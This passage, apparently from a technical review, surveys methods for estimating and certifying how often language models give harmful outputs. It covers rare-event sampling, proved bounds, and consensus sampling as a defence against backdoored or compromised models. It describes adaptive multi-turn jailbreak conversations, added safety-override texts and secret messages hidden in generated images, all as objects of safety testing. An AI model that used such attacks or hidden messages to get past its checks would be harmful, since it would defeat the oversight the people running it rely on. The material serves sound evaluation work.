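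Testing how well importance sampling works for very rare events required events with known probabilities. One type was the appearance of a given word within the next 50 tokens. The model gives a probability for that word at every step. Adding up these probabilities in ordinary outputs, stopping once the word appears, gives an unbiased estimate even if the word never appears. A tester who defines harm as a single forbidden token could use this calculation directly.

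They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For word events on the smaller model with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, they drew 128 outputs per estimate from a finished proposal. On average, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events between 10^-8 and 10^-7, importance sampling needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling, including the time to prepare the proposal. For more common events, the preparation takes more time than it saves. Estimating an event with a probability of 0.26% took about 60 times as much computing time as with plain sampling.

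The method helped less when an event could happen in more ways. It reduced the number of outputs needed by a factor of up to 2,090 for three given words in a fixed order, but by a factor of at most 196 for three words in any order. Harmful replies can take far more forms than three words in six orders, so these experiments probably overstate how much the method would help in safety testing.

### Splitting: more samples for promising beginnings

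Splitting leaves the model unaltered and treats a rare outcome as a series of less rare steps. If one output in a million is harmful, perhaps one in a thousand begins in a way that makes harm more likely, and one in a thousand of those ends in harm. The tester generates outputs in stages and, after each stage, copies the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in harm and drops some of the others.

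Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a form of splitting from physics simulations:

1. Start N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend each one by a few tokens with the original model.
3. Sort the partial outputs into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in harm.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
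5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted partial outputs look promising, so together they have a weight of 1%. If each group then gets 500 places, each promising output has a weight of 0.002% (1% ÷ 500) and each of the others has a weight of 0.198% (99% ÷ 500). If 100 of the 500 promising outputs end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated probability of harm is 100 × 0.002%, or 0.2%.

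Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups. The grouping affects only how much the estimates vary. They tested a very small story-writing model on a prompt whose probability of producing a toxic story was 0.00124%, as estimated from about 1.05 million plain outputs. Each run of their method was limited to 14,336 outputs. The best grouping used the model's internal activations at first and the judge's score later, and it was as precise as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many outputs. Grouping by the judge's score throughout was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many outputs, because a story's first few words rarely show whether it will become toxic.

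Random grouping was the worst method in the table, returning an estimate of zero in 91.2% of runs. It also had the highest effective sample size, 4,085 compared with about 750 for the other groupings. Only 0.1% of its outputs were harmful, so nearly all of that effective sample must have been harmless text. Effective sample size is therefore not a reliable sign of a method's quality here.

The reference probability in this experiment was estimated from about 13 toxic stories, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.0007% to 0.0021%. That is too wide to rank methods whose average estimates differ by a few percent. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, where splitting came closer to the reference than importance sampling did. However, the probabilities there were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to estimate by plain sampling. In two of the three harm categories, the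 importance-sampling proposal produced harmful outputs less often than the original model, although it is meant to produce them more often. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how importance sampling performs with a good proposal.

Splitting does have a clear advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues set up each method to estimate the probability of a toxicity score above 5, then reused the same outputs to estimate the probability of a score above 3. The true probability rose from 0.0044% to 0.029%. Importance sampling and a related method underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because their proposals made outputs that met the old definition more likely. The splitting estimates that used internal activations were within about 2% of it. A tester who revises the judge's instructions after an importance-sampling run should build a new proposal and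 draw new outputs.

### Scoring the estimators

A developer choosing between such methods will want to compare their errors on events with known probabilities, but the ranking can depend on how error is measured. Under mean squared relative error, a standard measure, an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. An estimate of zero has an error of only 1, the maximum for any underestimate, so a method that always answers "zero" looks reasonably accurate. Yang and colleagues instead measure how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the truth, count a zero as an infinite error, and report the value that 95% of estimates stay within.

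Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, want a score that stays finite for zero estimates, so that methods which sometimes return zero can still be compared. Their score is a proper one, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For a true probability q and an estimate z, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = z.

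The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at z = 0. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate's penalty is almost five times the high one's.

One study compared four methods on models with one, two and four layers. Unlike in the rest of this section, the prompts were random and the decoding was greedy. The event was that a given token came out as the most likely one, and its true probability ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-5. With α = 1.5, a splitting method had the lowest penalty on two of the models and tied on the third. With α = 2, a method that systematically overestimated did better. Two methods based on importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero.

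For a safety claim, underestimating the failure probability is usually worse than overestimating it, so the higher α is usually the safer choice. But a developer should choose α before seeing the results. Sampling error in the reference values also limits the comparison. At a probability of 10^-9, the benchmark's 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the standard error is nearly 50% of the estimate.

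### Why an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

Importance sampling and splitting are unbiased, so their estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions. But a tester has only one estimate, and it is almost certainly too low when many underestimates are balanced by rare, huge overestimates, as in the example with forms A and B.

Dividing an unbiased estimate of p by 20 gives a valid 95% lower confidence bound, though no comparable rule gives an upper bound. The estimate is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 0.01% therefore supports the claim that p is at least 0.0005%.

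The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors doesn't solve the problem, because the tester has to compute the standard error from the observed weights. In the bad example, the standard error is about 9% of the estimate, so the interval runs from roughly 0.0008% to 0.0012% and misses the true value of 0.01%.

Without assumptions about what the harmful outputs look like, no proposal can give an upper bound from fewer outputs than plain sampling needs. Suppose all possible outputs are divided into 1,000 groups, each with a probability of 0.1% under the original model. The proposal's probabilities for these groups also add up to 100%, so at least one group has a probability of 0.1% or less under the proposal. If the harmful outputs are that group, the proposal is no more likely to find them than plain sampling is. Ruling out a p of 0.1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000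 outputs either way.

Importance sampling needs fewer outputs because it samples more heavily where the tester expects harm. That expectation is often right, and the resulting estimate can be far more informative than a count of zero. But if a tester draws 1,000 outputs from a proposal distribution and estimates a failure rate of one in a million, the assumption-free upper bound is still no better than the 0.3% that 1,000 failure-free outputs sampled directly from the model would give. Parulekar and Liu therefore call their method empirical risk estimation, not safety certification.

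### Diagnostics to report

Several checks can expose a bad estimate, but an estimate that passes them all may still be wrong. The most useful check for importance sampling is to take harmful outputs from another source, such as plain sampling, manual testing or user reports, and compute the weight P/Q for each. In the bad example, a single instance of form B would reveal the problem, because its weight would be 9,000 while the sampled outputs have weights of 0.00005. Another check is to repeat the estimate with a second proposal built in a different way. If the two estimates clearly differ, the higher one is usually closer to the truth, since missing a form of harm can only lower the typical estimate.

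Repeating the whole procedure shows how much the estimates vary. The report should give the individual estimates or their range, along with the share of runs that returned zero, because an average can hide both the variation and the zeros. It should also state the smallest probability at which the tester has checked the method against plain sampling or an event of known probability. For example, an estimate of 10^-9 from a method checked down to 10^-4 is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000.

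A tester can check a forecasting method on data already collected. With 100 attempts per prompt, the tester can fit SABER to the first 10, forecast the rate at 100, and compare the forecast with the observed rate. To check forecasts across prompts, the tester can set aside entire requests with all their rewordings and forecast the worst of those. A method that fails this check shouldn't be used for the real forecast. Passing shows only that the method can extrapolate by a factor of ten within the observed range, and the next factor of ten may be different.

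| Method | Hidden failure | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to more attempts | Prompts with p below 1/n don't follow the beta shape | n and N, fitted a and b, rehearsal result, a second forecast that allows for prompts that never fail |
| Extreme-value forecast | The most dangerous prompts are of a kind absent from the test | Number of prompts, how many of the highest scores the fit uses, how the forecast changes with that number |
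| Importance sampling | The proposal misses some forms of harm | Number of harmful draws, share of the estimate due to the largest weight, weights of harmful outputs found elsewhere |
| Splitting | The groups don't separate dangerous beginnings from safe ones | Share of runs that returned zero, number of separate beginnings behind the harmful outputs |

The last entry matters because copies share their opening text, so a hundred harmful outputs that all continue the same partial output provide little more evidence than a single observation.

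## Proxy measures and certified bounds on an existing model

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the harm probability p without proving an upper limit on it. Many published safety numbers, such as refusal rates and average toxicity scores, are less directly related to p. These are proxy measures, which people expect to move with p even though no proved inequality links the two. A certified bound comes with such an inequality. The bounds discussed here apply to an existing model, unlike methods that change the sampler so that a limit holds by construction.

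### Telling a bound from a proxy

Anyone who presents a number as a bound should be able to fill in a column of this table. The two example columns cover the clean test of 300 outputs and the single harmful text from the start.

| What to ask for | 300 clean outputs from one prompt | One harmful text with probability 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | p for that prompt | p for that prompt |
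| Inequality | p is at most 0.99% | p is at least 0.04% |
| Proof | With a higher p, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time | p is a sum that includes this text's probability |
| Assumptions | Independent outputs; protocol, judge and sample size fixed beforehand | The token probabilities are those of the sampler in question |
| Confidence | 95% | Certain |

Most proxies fail at the second row. For some, a true inequality relates the proxy to p, but it is so loose that the proxy can improve a great deal while p stays the same.

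**Refusal rate.** If refusals are never harmful, p is at most 1 minus the refusal rate. This bound is usually too weak to be of much use. For a model that refuses 20% of requests, it shows only that p is at most 80%. Extra refusals lower p only if they replace harmful answers, so a model that refuses more harmless questions raises its refusal rate without lowering p. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated five-question conversations with six models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused about 20% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 about 15%, but gpt-oss was probably the more dangerous of the two. In the typical scenario about chemical or biological weapons, when the questions adapted to refusals, the 95% interval for the chance of at least one harmful answer ran from 10% to 34% for gpt-oss and from 0.1% to 11% for Claude.

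**Benchmark attack success rate.** A benchmark can bound the failure rate on its own prompts. For a service where those prompts make up a share s of traffic, the inequality is

p ≤ s × ASR + (1 − s),

with p averaged over the traffic. When s is tiny, the limit is close to 100%. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the 200 prompts of a public benchmark, and the success rate on them falls from 10% to 0%. If the model learned only those prompts, similar requests in other words still succeed 10% of the time.

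Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of gap by comparing random conversations with fixed ones built from the same questions. On cybercrime, the lower end of the interval for random conversations was more than 5 points above the fixed conversations' success rate in 16 of 160 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4 and 38 for Mistral Large. Each fixed rate is based on only about 20 conversations, so chance explains some of these cases. Gaps this large were far more common when random conversations were compared with single questions (95 of 160 for Claude), but a conversation has five chances to produce a harmful answer instead of one.

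**Mean toxicity score.** Suppose a classifier scores outputs from 0 to 1, and the judge counts 0.5 and above as harmful. In an old model, 98% of outputs score 0.2 and 2% score 0.9, for a mean of 0.214. A new model's ordinary outputs are more polite and score 0.05, but 2% of its outputs still score 0.9. The mean falls by more than two thirds, to 0.067, while p stays at 2%. By Markov's inequality, the share of outputs scoring at least 0.5 cannot exceed the mean divided by 0.5. This certified bound also falls, from 43% to 13%, even though p has not changed.

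**Probability of a refusal opening.** A tester with access to token probabilities can compute how likely a reply is to begin with a given refusal phrase, without drawing any samples. In the example from the start, the model opened with a refusal 98% of the time, and one in a thousand of those replies turned harmful anyway, which made p about 1.1%. Suppose further training raises the share of refusal openings to 99.5%, but 1% of those replies now turn harmful. If half of the other replies are still harmful, p rises to 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.2%. To get an upper bound on p, the tester has to add the probability that a reply opens with a refusal and is still harmful to the probability that it doesn't open with a refusal. The first of these is as hard to measure as p.

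Such replies do occur. Several of the texts that Nazeri and colleagues found with their search began with a warning or a partial refusal and then supplied the content that the judge was set to detect. A reasoning model can also reach a refusal in its reasoning and then depart from it in its answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning texts from two open models that reached a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. After 5.8% of these texts for one model and 3.0% for the other, the answer was proved to have a more than 10% chance of being toxic. The shares were much higher in a coding task, where 22% and 49% of the reasoning texts that contained a safe draft led to an answer proved to have a more than 10% chance of being insecure. Each task used only ten prompts, so these percentages may not carry over to others.

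### Adding up the harmful branches

The probability of one harmful text is a lower bound on p, and adding the probabilities of other harmful texts raises that bound. Nazeri and colleagues organise the search for these texts as a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each possible next token starts a branch. Nodes along a branch are partial replies, and the leaves are complete replies.

The tree is far too large to explore fully, so the search has to guess where the harmful replies are:

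1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies from a model without safety training. Average the tested model's internal activations over each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with harm.
2. Score each partial text by its probability and by how closely its activations point in that direction, and pick the one with the highest score.
3. Compute its next-token probabilities and add its K most likely continuations to the tree.
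4. If the judge labels one of these harmful, add its probability to the total and explore it no further. Otherwise keep it for later.
5. After half the budget, stop branching. Extend the most promising partial texts with the single most likely token at each step, until the judge flags them or they reach the length limit.

Suppose the search finds three harmful partial texts with probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.00002. They add up to 0.00052, so p is at least 0.052%. This bound is valid as long as each text's probability is right and the search counts no reply twice. The search doesn't extend a partial text once the judge has flagged it, so none of the counted texts is the beginning of another. Unexplored branches can only add to p, since probabilities are never negative. The proof doesn't use the activations or the scoring formula. If the guessed direction is useless, the search finds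 little, so the bound is low but still valid.

An implementation has to meet both conditions. The paper's pseudocode for the last step doesn't remove a partial text from the list after counting it. A program that follows this literally could count the same replies again, and the total would no longer be a valid bound. The probabilities must come from the sampler that the claim is about. If the software applies top-k truncation, the result is a bound for a service that truncates in the same way. A bound for untruncated sampling requires the probabilities from before truncation.

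Once the judge labels a partial text harmful, it must also label every continuation harmful. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, because later text cannot remove a word. A judge that considers the whole reply may not meet it. Suppose a reply begins with a complete scam email, which has a probability of 1%, and 90% of the continuations contain an explanation of how to recognise it as fraud. If the judge flags the email alone but accepts it with the explanation, the search adds 1% to the total when the true contribution is 0.1%. The tester can avoid this by counting only complete replies, which requires following each branch to its end, or by defining a reply as harmful if any beginning of it is harmful.

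### What 0, 5.2% and 4 in 10 million support

In Nazeri and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, described at the start, the judge was a list of three terms. The width of the sampling interval implies that plain sampling produced about 69 short replies from its budget of 1,000 tokens. Raising K from 10 to 20 in the search lowered the proved lower bound only slightly, from 4.25 × 10^-7 to 4.08 × 10^-7.

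| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling: 0 | None of about 69 replies contained a listed term | The model never produces one |
| 95% upper bound: 0.052 | With 95% confidence, p for this prompt is at most 5.2% | p is close to 5.2%, or close to 0 |
| Proved lower bound: about 4 in 10 million | p for this prompt is at least about one in 2.4 million | p is small |

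The lower bound refutes claims that p is zero or that it is below one in ten million. It is consistent with p being one in a million or one in twenty. The statistical upper bound is about 120,000 times the proved lower bound, and neither shows where p lies between them.

No lower bound on p, however small, can show that a model is safe, because a poor search can give a low bound even when p is high. In another of the experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the search proved that p was at least 5.7 × 10^-16. Plain sampling with the same budget found harmful replies 10% of the time, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 23.5%. The lower end of that interval is nearly 50 trillion times the proved bound, which was so low because the search had spent its tokens on unlikely branches. When harm is common enough to sample, plain sampling gives the better lower limit, though only with 95% confidence.

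### Proving an upper bound as well

To prove an upper bound, a tester must account for harmless replies too. BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues' program, explores the same kind of tree but always expands the most probable unfinished text, whether or not it looks harmful. The total probability of the harmful replies found so far is a lower bound on p. One minus the total probability of the confirmed harmless replies is an upper bound, because everything unexplored might be harmful. BEAVER can ignore very unlikely tokens to save memory, as long as it adds their probability to the unexplored part.

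Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, with adversarial instructions added to each prompt. In the toxicity task, replies were at most 32 tokens long. For Qwen3-4B, the average lower bound on p was 9.2% and the average upper bound was 31.6%. BEAVER proved that p was above 10% for 54 prompts and at most 10% for 142, and left the other 104 undecided. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

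The paper reports that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many dangerous prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. That sampling method also had to give certain answers, so it could use only the exact probabilities of the replies it drew. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can learn much more from samples. If 29 replies are all clean, the tester can conclude that p is below 10% after generating at most 928 tokens, whereas BEAVER's budget in this task was 2,500 model calls of one token each. At such thresholds, the proof gives certainty about the output distribution but saves little work. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes impractical for long replies, because the unexplored part grows with every token. The method also doesn't work on a model available only through a service that hides its token probabilities.

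### Certifying a distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt is of little use to an operator who receives millions of different prompts. Statistical certification covers a population of prompts by defining it exactly, drawing prompts from it at random and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval from the labels. The arithmetic is the same as for any random test, but the written definition of the population is new, and anyone can use it to repeat the sampling.

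*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such definitions. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes might be questions or objects on a road and whose edges connect related ones. Each run draws some nodes at random, inserts them into a prompt template, sends the prompt to the model and has a judge label the answer. Lumos repeats this a fixed number of times and computes the interval. The runs must be independent and follow the same probabilities. The judge therefore must not carry anything over from one run to the next, or change during the test, as a commercial model would if its provider updated it partway through.

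One set of programs tests models that answer questions about road scenes. Each program samples the contents of a scene at random, a driving simulator draws the picture, and the correct answer follows from the sampled contents. With 200 scenes per test, the 95% intervals were between 7 and 15 percentage points wide. When Qwen2-VL-7B was asked whether a right turn was possible, the interval for its accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The difference is large and convincing. Chaudhary and colleagues call the answers in rain unsafe, but the interval bounds how often the model is wrong, not how often its answers are dangerous. The road was always clear for the turn, so every wrong answer advised against a turn that was possible, and most of these errors would delay a car rather than cause a crash.

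Sampling settings also matter for these certificates. In a privacy test with 50 prompts for each of ten populations, Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to bound the probability that Qwen3-4B would not reveal an email address. The bounds averaged 52% and 76%, so the model leaked an address at least 24% of the time on average. With one sampled reply per prompt, the interval for not leaking was 94% to 99%. The paper attributes this gap to the default decoding settings used for the single replies, whereas BEAVER works with the model's unmodified probabilities. Looking at one reply instead of all of them cannot explain the gap, because both methods have the same average under the same settings.

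### Certifying conversations

Wang and colleagues apply statistical certification to conversations, where a user can approach a harmful goal through questions that look innocent one by one. Their main tests use 68 harmful goals, 28 chemical or biological and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote questions around related people and books, and the researchers kept 100. A graph connects questions with similar but not nearly identical meanings. A conversation consists of five different questions, chosen in one of four ways:

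- at random, with a text meant to override the model's safety training added to a question 20% of the time
- along a path of connected questions
- along such a path, but ending close to the harmful goal
- adaptively, tending towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal

The target quantity is the chance that at least one of the five answers reveals what the goal asks for, according to GPT-4o as the judge. For each goal and each way of choosing, the researchers drew 50 conversations. In the adaptive design, the questions depend on the model's earlier answers, but separate conversations remain independent, so the interval is still valid. These are the medians of the lower and upper limits for adaptive conversations:

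| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the levels don't describe current models. Each underlying interval is for a single goal. The medians describe a typical goal and are not themselves 95% intervals.

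A sample of 50 conversations can show that a model is dangerous but is too small to show that it is safe. The highest median lower limit was 72%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with the override texts. A model with no harmful conversations in 50 still has an upper limit of 7.1%. The intervals between these extremes are up to 29 percentage points wide, so Claude and gpt-oss are hard to tell apart on cybercrime.

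A test of this kind has an advantage over a fixed list because random selection makes the result apply to conversations that nobody tried. Wang and colleagues stress that the test covers up to 100^5, or ten billion, conversations, while a benchmark might contain 20. But the size of the population doesn't affect the interval, so fifty random draws give the same precision for ten billion conversations as for a thousand.

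The selection method also changed the results considerably. For Claude on cybercrime, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and override texts, and 19.5% to 46.7% with adaptive questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the override texts produced the higher figures. A certificate for one kind of conversation is therefore only a proxy for the risk in another, even when the questions and goals are the same.

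### How many outputs until the first unsafe one?

An operator might prefer a warning about each prompt as it arrives. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) predicts T, the number of outputs a prompt needs until the first unsafe one. If outputs are independent and each is unsafe with the same probability p, the chance that T is at least m is (1 − p)^(m − 1). When p is 1%, there is a 90% chance that the first 10 outputs are all safe. When p is 0.1%, the same chance covers the first 105. T is also well defined when p changes between attempts, for example because an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

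Most prompts produce no unsafe output within any affordable number of samples. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods:

1. Sample each of a large set of training prompts many times, and train a model to predict from the text of a prompt how large T is likely to be.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts. Choose at random which of them to test, with known chances, and sample each chosen prompt up to its predicted limit.
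3. For each possible level of caution, estimate how often T falls below the predicted bound. Give each tested prompt a weight of one over its chance of selection.
4. Keep the least cautious level at which this error rate, there and at all more cautious levels, is at most 10%.
5. For a new prompt, compute the bound from its text, without drawing any outputs.

A poor prediction model makes the bounds less useful but not invalid, because the calibration corrects for its errors. The proof requires that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and that the tester doesn't change the sampling limits in response to the outputs.

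The proved coverage is somewhat below the 90% target. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the shortfall is at most

√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ the largest possible weight. For n = 20,000 and δ = 5%, the shortfall is about 3 points if the tester samples every prompt. If some prompts have only a one in ten chance of selection, γ is 10 and the shortfall grows to about 18 points, leaving a guarantee of 72%. Limiting γ is therefore a central part of the design.

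In practice, coverage was better than that. The researchers generated about 30 million continuations of the 99,442 sentence openings in a public toxicity dataset, using the very small model Llama 3.2 1B, and judged them with an automatic classifier. Over five runs, their method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget they tried. Bounds taken directly from the prediction model were too cautious, and a simpler way of dividing the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

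### Coverage on average is not coverage for each prompt

The 90% is an average over prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive. For 800 of them the method predicts that T is at least 1, which is always true and therefore uninformative. For the other 200 it predicts that T is at least 1,000. If half of those 200 fail on the first output and the rest meet the bound, the bound is right for 900 of the 1,000 prompts, which satisfies the 90% guarantee. But if an operator exempts the 200 apparently safe prompts from filtering, the bound is wrong for half of the exempted prompts.

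Davidov and colleagues also warn that users cannot pick out prompts with especially high or low bounds and expect 90% coverage within that group, but picking out such prompts is the most obvious use for the method. If the coverage held for each prompt, a bound of 100 would imply a p of at most 0.11% for that prompt, given independent outputs. Because the coverage holds only on average across prompts, p for any particular prompt with that bound could be 100%.

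The average guarantee is still useful for planning. An operator who stops sampling each prompt just before its predicted bound can expect at most about 10% of prompts to produce an unsafe output before the stop, as long as the traffic stays the same. To make a claim about one important prompt, the operator has to sample that prompt. To make a claim about a group, such as all prompts with a bound above 1,000, the operator can define the group beforehand, draw new prompts from it and measure their error rate.

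### Certificates relative to a judge and a distribution

All these guarantees depend on a judge, and all except those about a single prompt also depend on a population of prompts. Critics can fairly object that a proof about a word list or an invented set of conversations is not a proof about harm. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* adds that learned judges can create dependencies that invalidate the statistics, so a system can appear certified while violating its safety constraints. For example, a developer might train a model against a judge and then use the same judge to certify it. The model may have learned to avoid the harmful outputs that the judge recognises, in which case a low flagged rate shows little about the harmful outputs that the judge misses.

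Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks and adversarial tests use the same judges, so an unreliable judge undermines every kind of evaluation. Chaudhary and colleagues make a similar point and treat better judges as a separate research problem, since a tester can replace the judge in a Lumos program without rewriting the rest. Both replies correctly show that certification is no worse than benchmarking in this respect, but the word "certified" can lead people to mistake a result for a proof, which few people do with a benchmark score.

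False alarms add up over a conversation as they do over repeated samples. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently, would flag 23% of harmless five-answer conversations. A perfectly safe model would then score about the same as gpt-oss on chemical and biological goals. The low figures for Claude suggest that GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was below 5%, at least on Claude's answers. These certificates need the same corrections for the judge's error rates as any other test.

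People can correct a lower bound from a tree search for a judge's false alarms, because the search lists the texts it counted, with their probabilities. They can read the list and remove any text that was wrongly counted. If a person would call the remaining texts harmful whatever followed them, the sum of their probabilities is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm as people define it. An upper bound can't be corrected this way, because the harmful outputs that the judge missed are mixed in with all the others it accepted.

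A certificate holds only for the population of prompts used in the test. This is less of a problem if the tester publishes the program that generates the prompts, because an operator with different users can then change the program and run the test again. Until that happens, the certificate is only a proxy measure for the operator's own traffic.

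## Safety bounds built into the sampling procedure

A developer who controls the sampler can discard an output before anyone sees it. If the discard rule caps the probability of every output, the cap also covers outputs that testers never sampled, and sometimes it holds for every possible prompt. The cap is always relative to a reference, such as the risk of other models or the text that a small specialised model would write. Enforcing it means refusing some requests, using more computing time, or both.

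### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address harms that nobody can reliably find by inspecting an output, such as a planted weakness in a long program or a secret message hidden in a picture. Their method combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For a given prompt it works as follows:

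1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
3. Take the average of the s smallest probabilities and divide it by the average of all k. Accept y with this probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

If one compromised model favours an output that the others would almost never produce, the ratio in step 3 is tiny and the sampler nearly always rejects that output.

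To derive the bound, let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities and g(y) the average of the s smallest.

1. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). It therefore returns y with probability f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y).
2. Adding up g(y) over all unsafe outputs gives the probability that a round returns an unsafe one.
3. For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no higher than the average over any fixed group of s models. Choose the s models with the lowest total risk on this prompt. The risk of one round is then at most the average risk of those s models.
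4. The chance that any of R rounds returns an unsafe output is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models).

This holds for every definition of "unsafe", and the sampler doesn't need a judge. The probability Z that a round returns an output is the sum of g(y) over all outputs, safe and unsafe. The abstention rate is therefore (1 − Z)^R.

Here is an example with three models, s = 2 and only three possible replies. Model 3 is compromised.

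| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance | Returned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reply A | 70% | 50% | 10% | 69% | 30% |
| Safe reply B | 29.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 56% | 14.95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.33% | 0.1% |

Using one of the three models at random would give a harmful reply 30% of the time. With consensus sampling, Z is 45.05%, and the results depend on R:

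| R | Abstention rate | Actual risk | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.22% | 1.0% |

Raising R makes the sampler return more answers, but 0.22% of them are harmful whatever the value of R (0.1/45.05). A report should give the harm rate per answer as well as per request, since a sampler that abstains 99% of the time has a low harm rate per request almost by default. A user who sends a refused request ten times with R = 5 has used 50 rounds, so the proved limit for the whole attempt is 50 times the average risk.

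### When the models share a flaw

Suppose an attack prompt makes models 1 and 2 give the harmful reply 80% of the time and each safe reply 10% of the time, while model 3 behaves as before. The average risk of the safest two models is now 80%, so the limit is useless for any R. The sampler returns the harmful reply 84% of the time and almost never abstains, because the models agree.

If the attack works on model 2 but not on model 1, only one safe model is left and the assumption that s = 2 is false. With R = 5, the risk is then 71%. If the operator had been more cautious and set s = 1, the risk would be 0.41%, with a proved limit of 0.5%, but the sampler would abstain on 59% of requests. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the same attack prompts often work on different current models. They expect the method to work better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in one model, because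 the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models.

The limit is also only as reliable as the evidence about the safe models. If a judge can recognise the harm, an operator could test all the models and use the safest, which avoids the factor of R. If no judge can recognise it, testing can't establish the average risk, so the operator has to argue for it from how the models were built. Consensus sampling is most useful in this second case, where a safe model's risk might be so small that it stays small even when multiplied by 5 or 50.

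### Overlap and the abstention rate

The safe models' output distributions have to overlap enough for the sampler to return anything. This overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model assigns to that output. With three models and s = 2, Z is at least half the overlap of the two safe models, whatever probabilities the third model assigns. An overlap of 20% therefore keeps the abstention rate to at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound under 1% takes 44 rounds, which makes the risk limit 44 times the average risk.

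Models can overlap far less on long texts. Suppose two safe models write 500 tokens, choosing each time between the same two words. One model picks the first word 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. If the choices are independent, the overlap is about 0.0006%. With a third model that blocks everything, the sampler would abstain about 99.7% of the time even after 1,000 rounds. Real models may overlap more because their choices are not independent. For example, a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep using it. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained in the same way had little overlap, and they see more promise in short or tightly specified answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula.

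The image experiment by Kalai and colleagues, which they call a sanity check, avoided this difficulty. Two of the three sources were the same unaltered image model, so they overlapped completely. The third used that model to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. It assigned probability 1 to its own picture, which made it about as easy to reject as possible. On 30 prompts, the sampler abstained 37% of the time with R = 1, 10% with R = 3 and never with R = 4. It returned no picture with a hidden number, which gives a 95% interval of 0 to 12% for the rate of such pictures.

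*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the frequent abstention and proposes a variant that always answers. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected outputs. Its risk limit has a second term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

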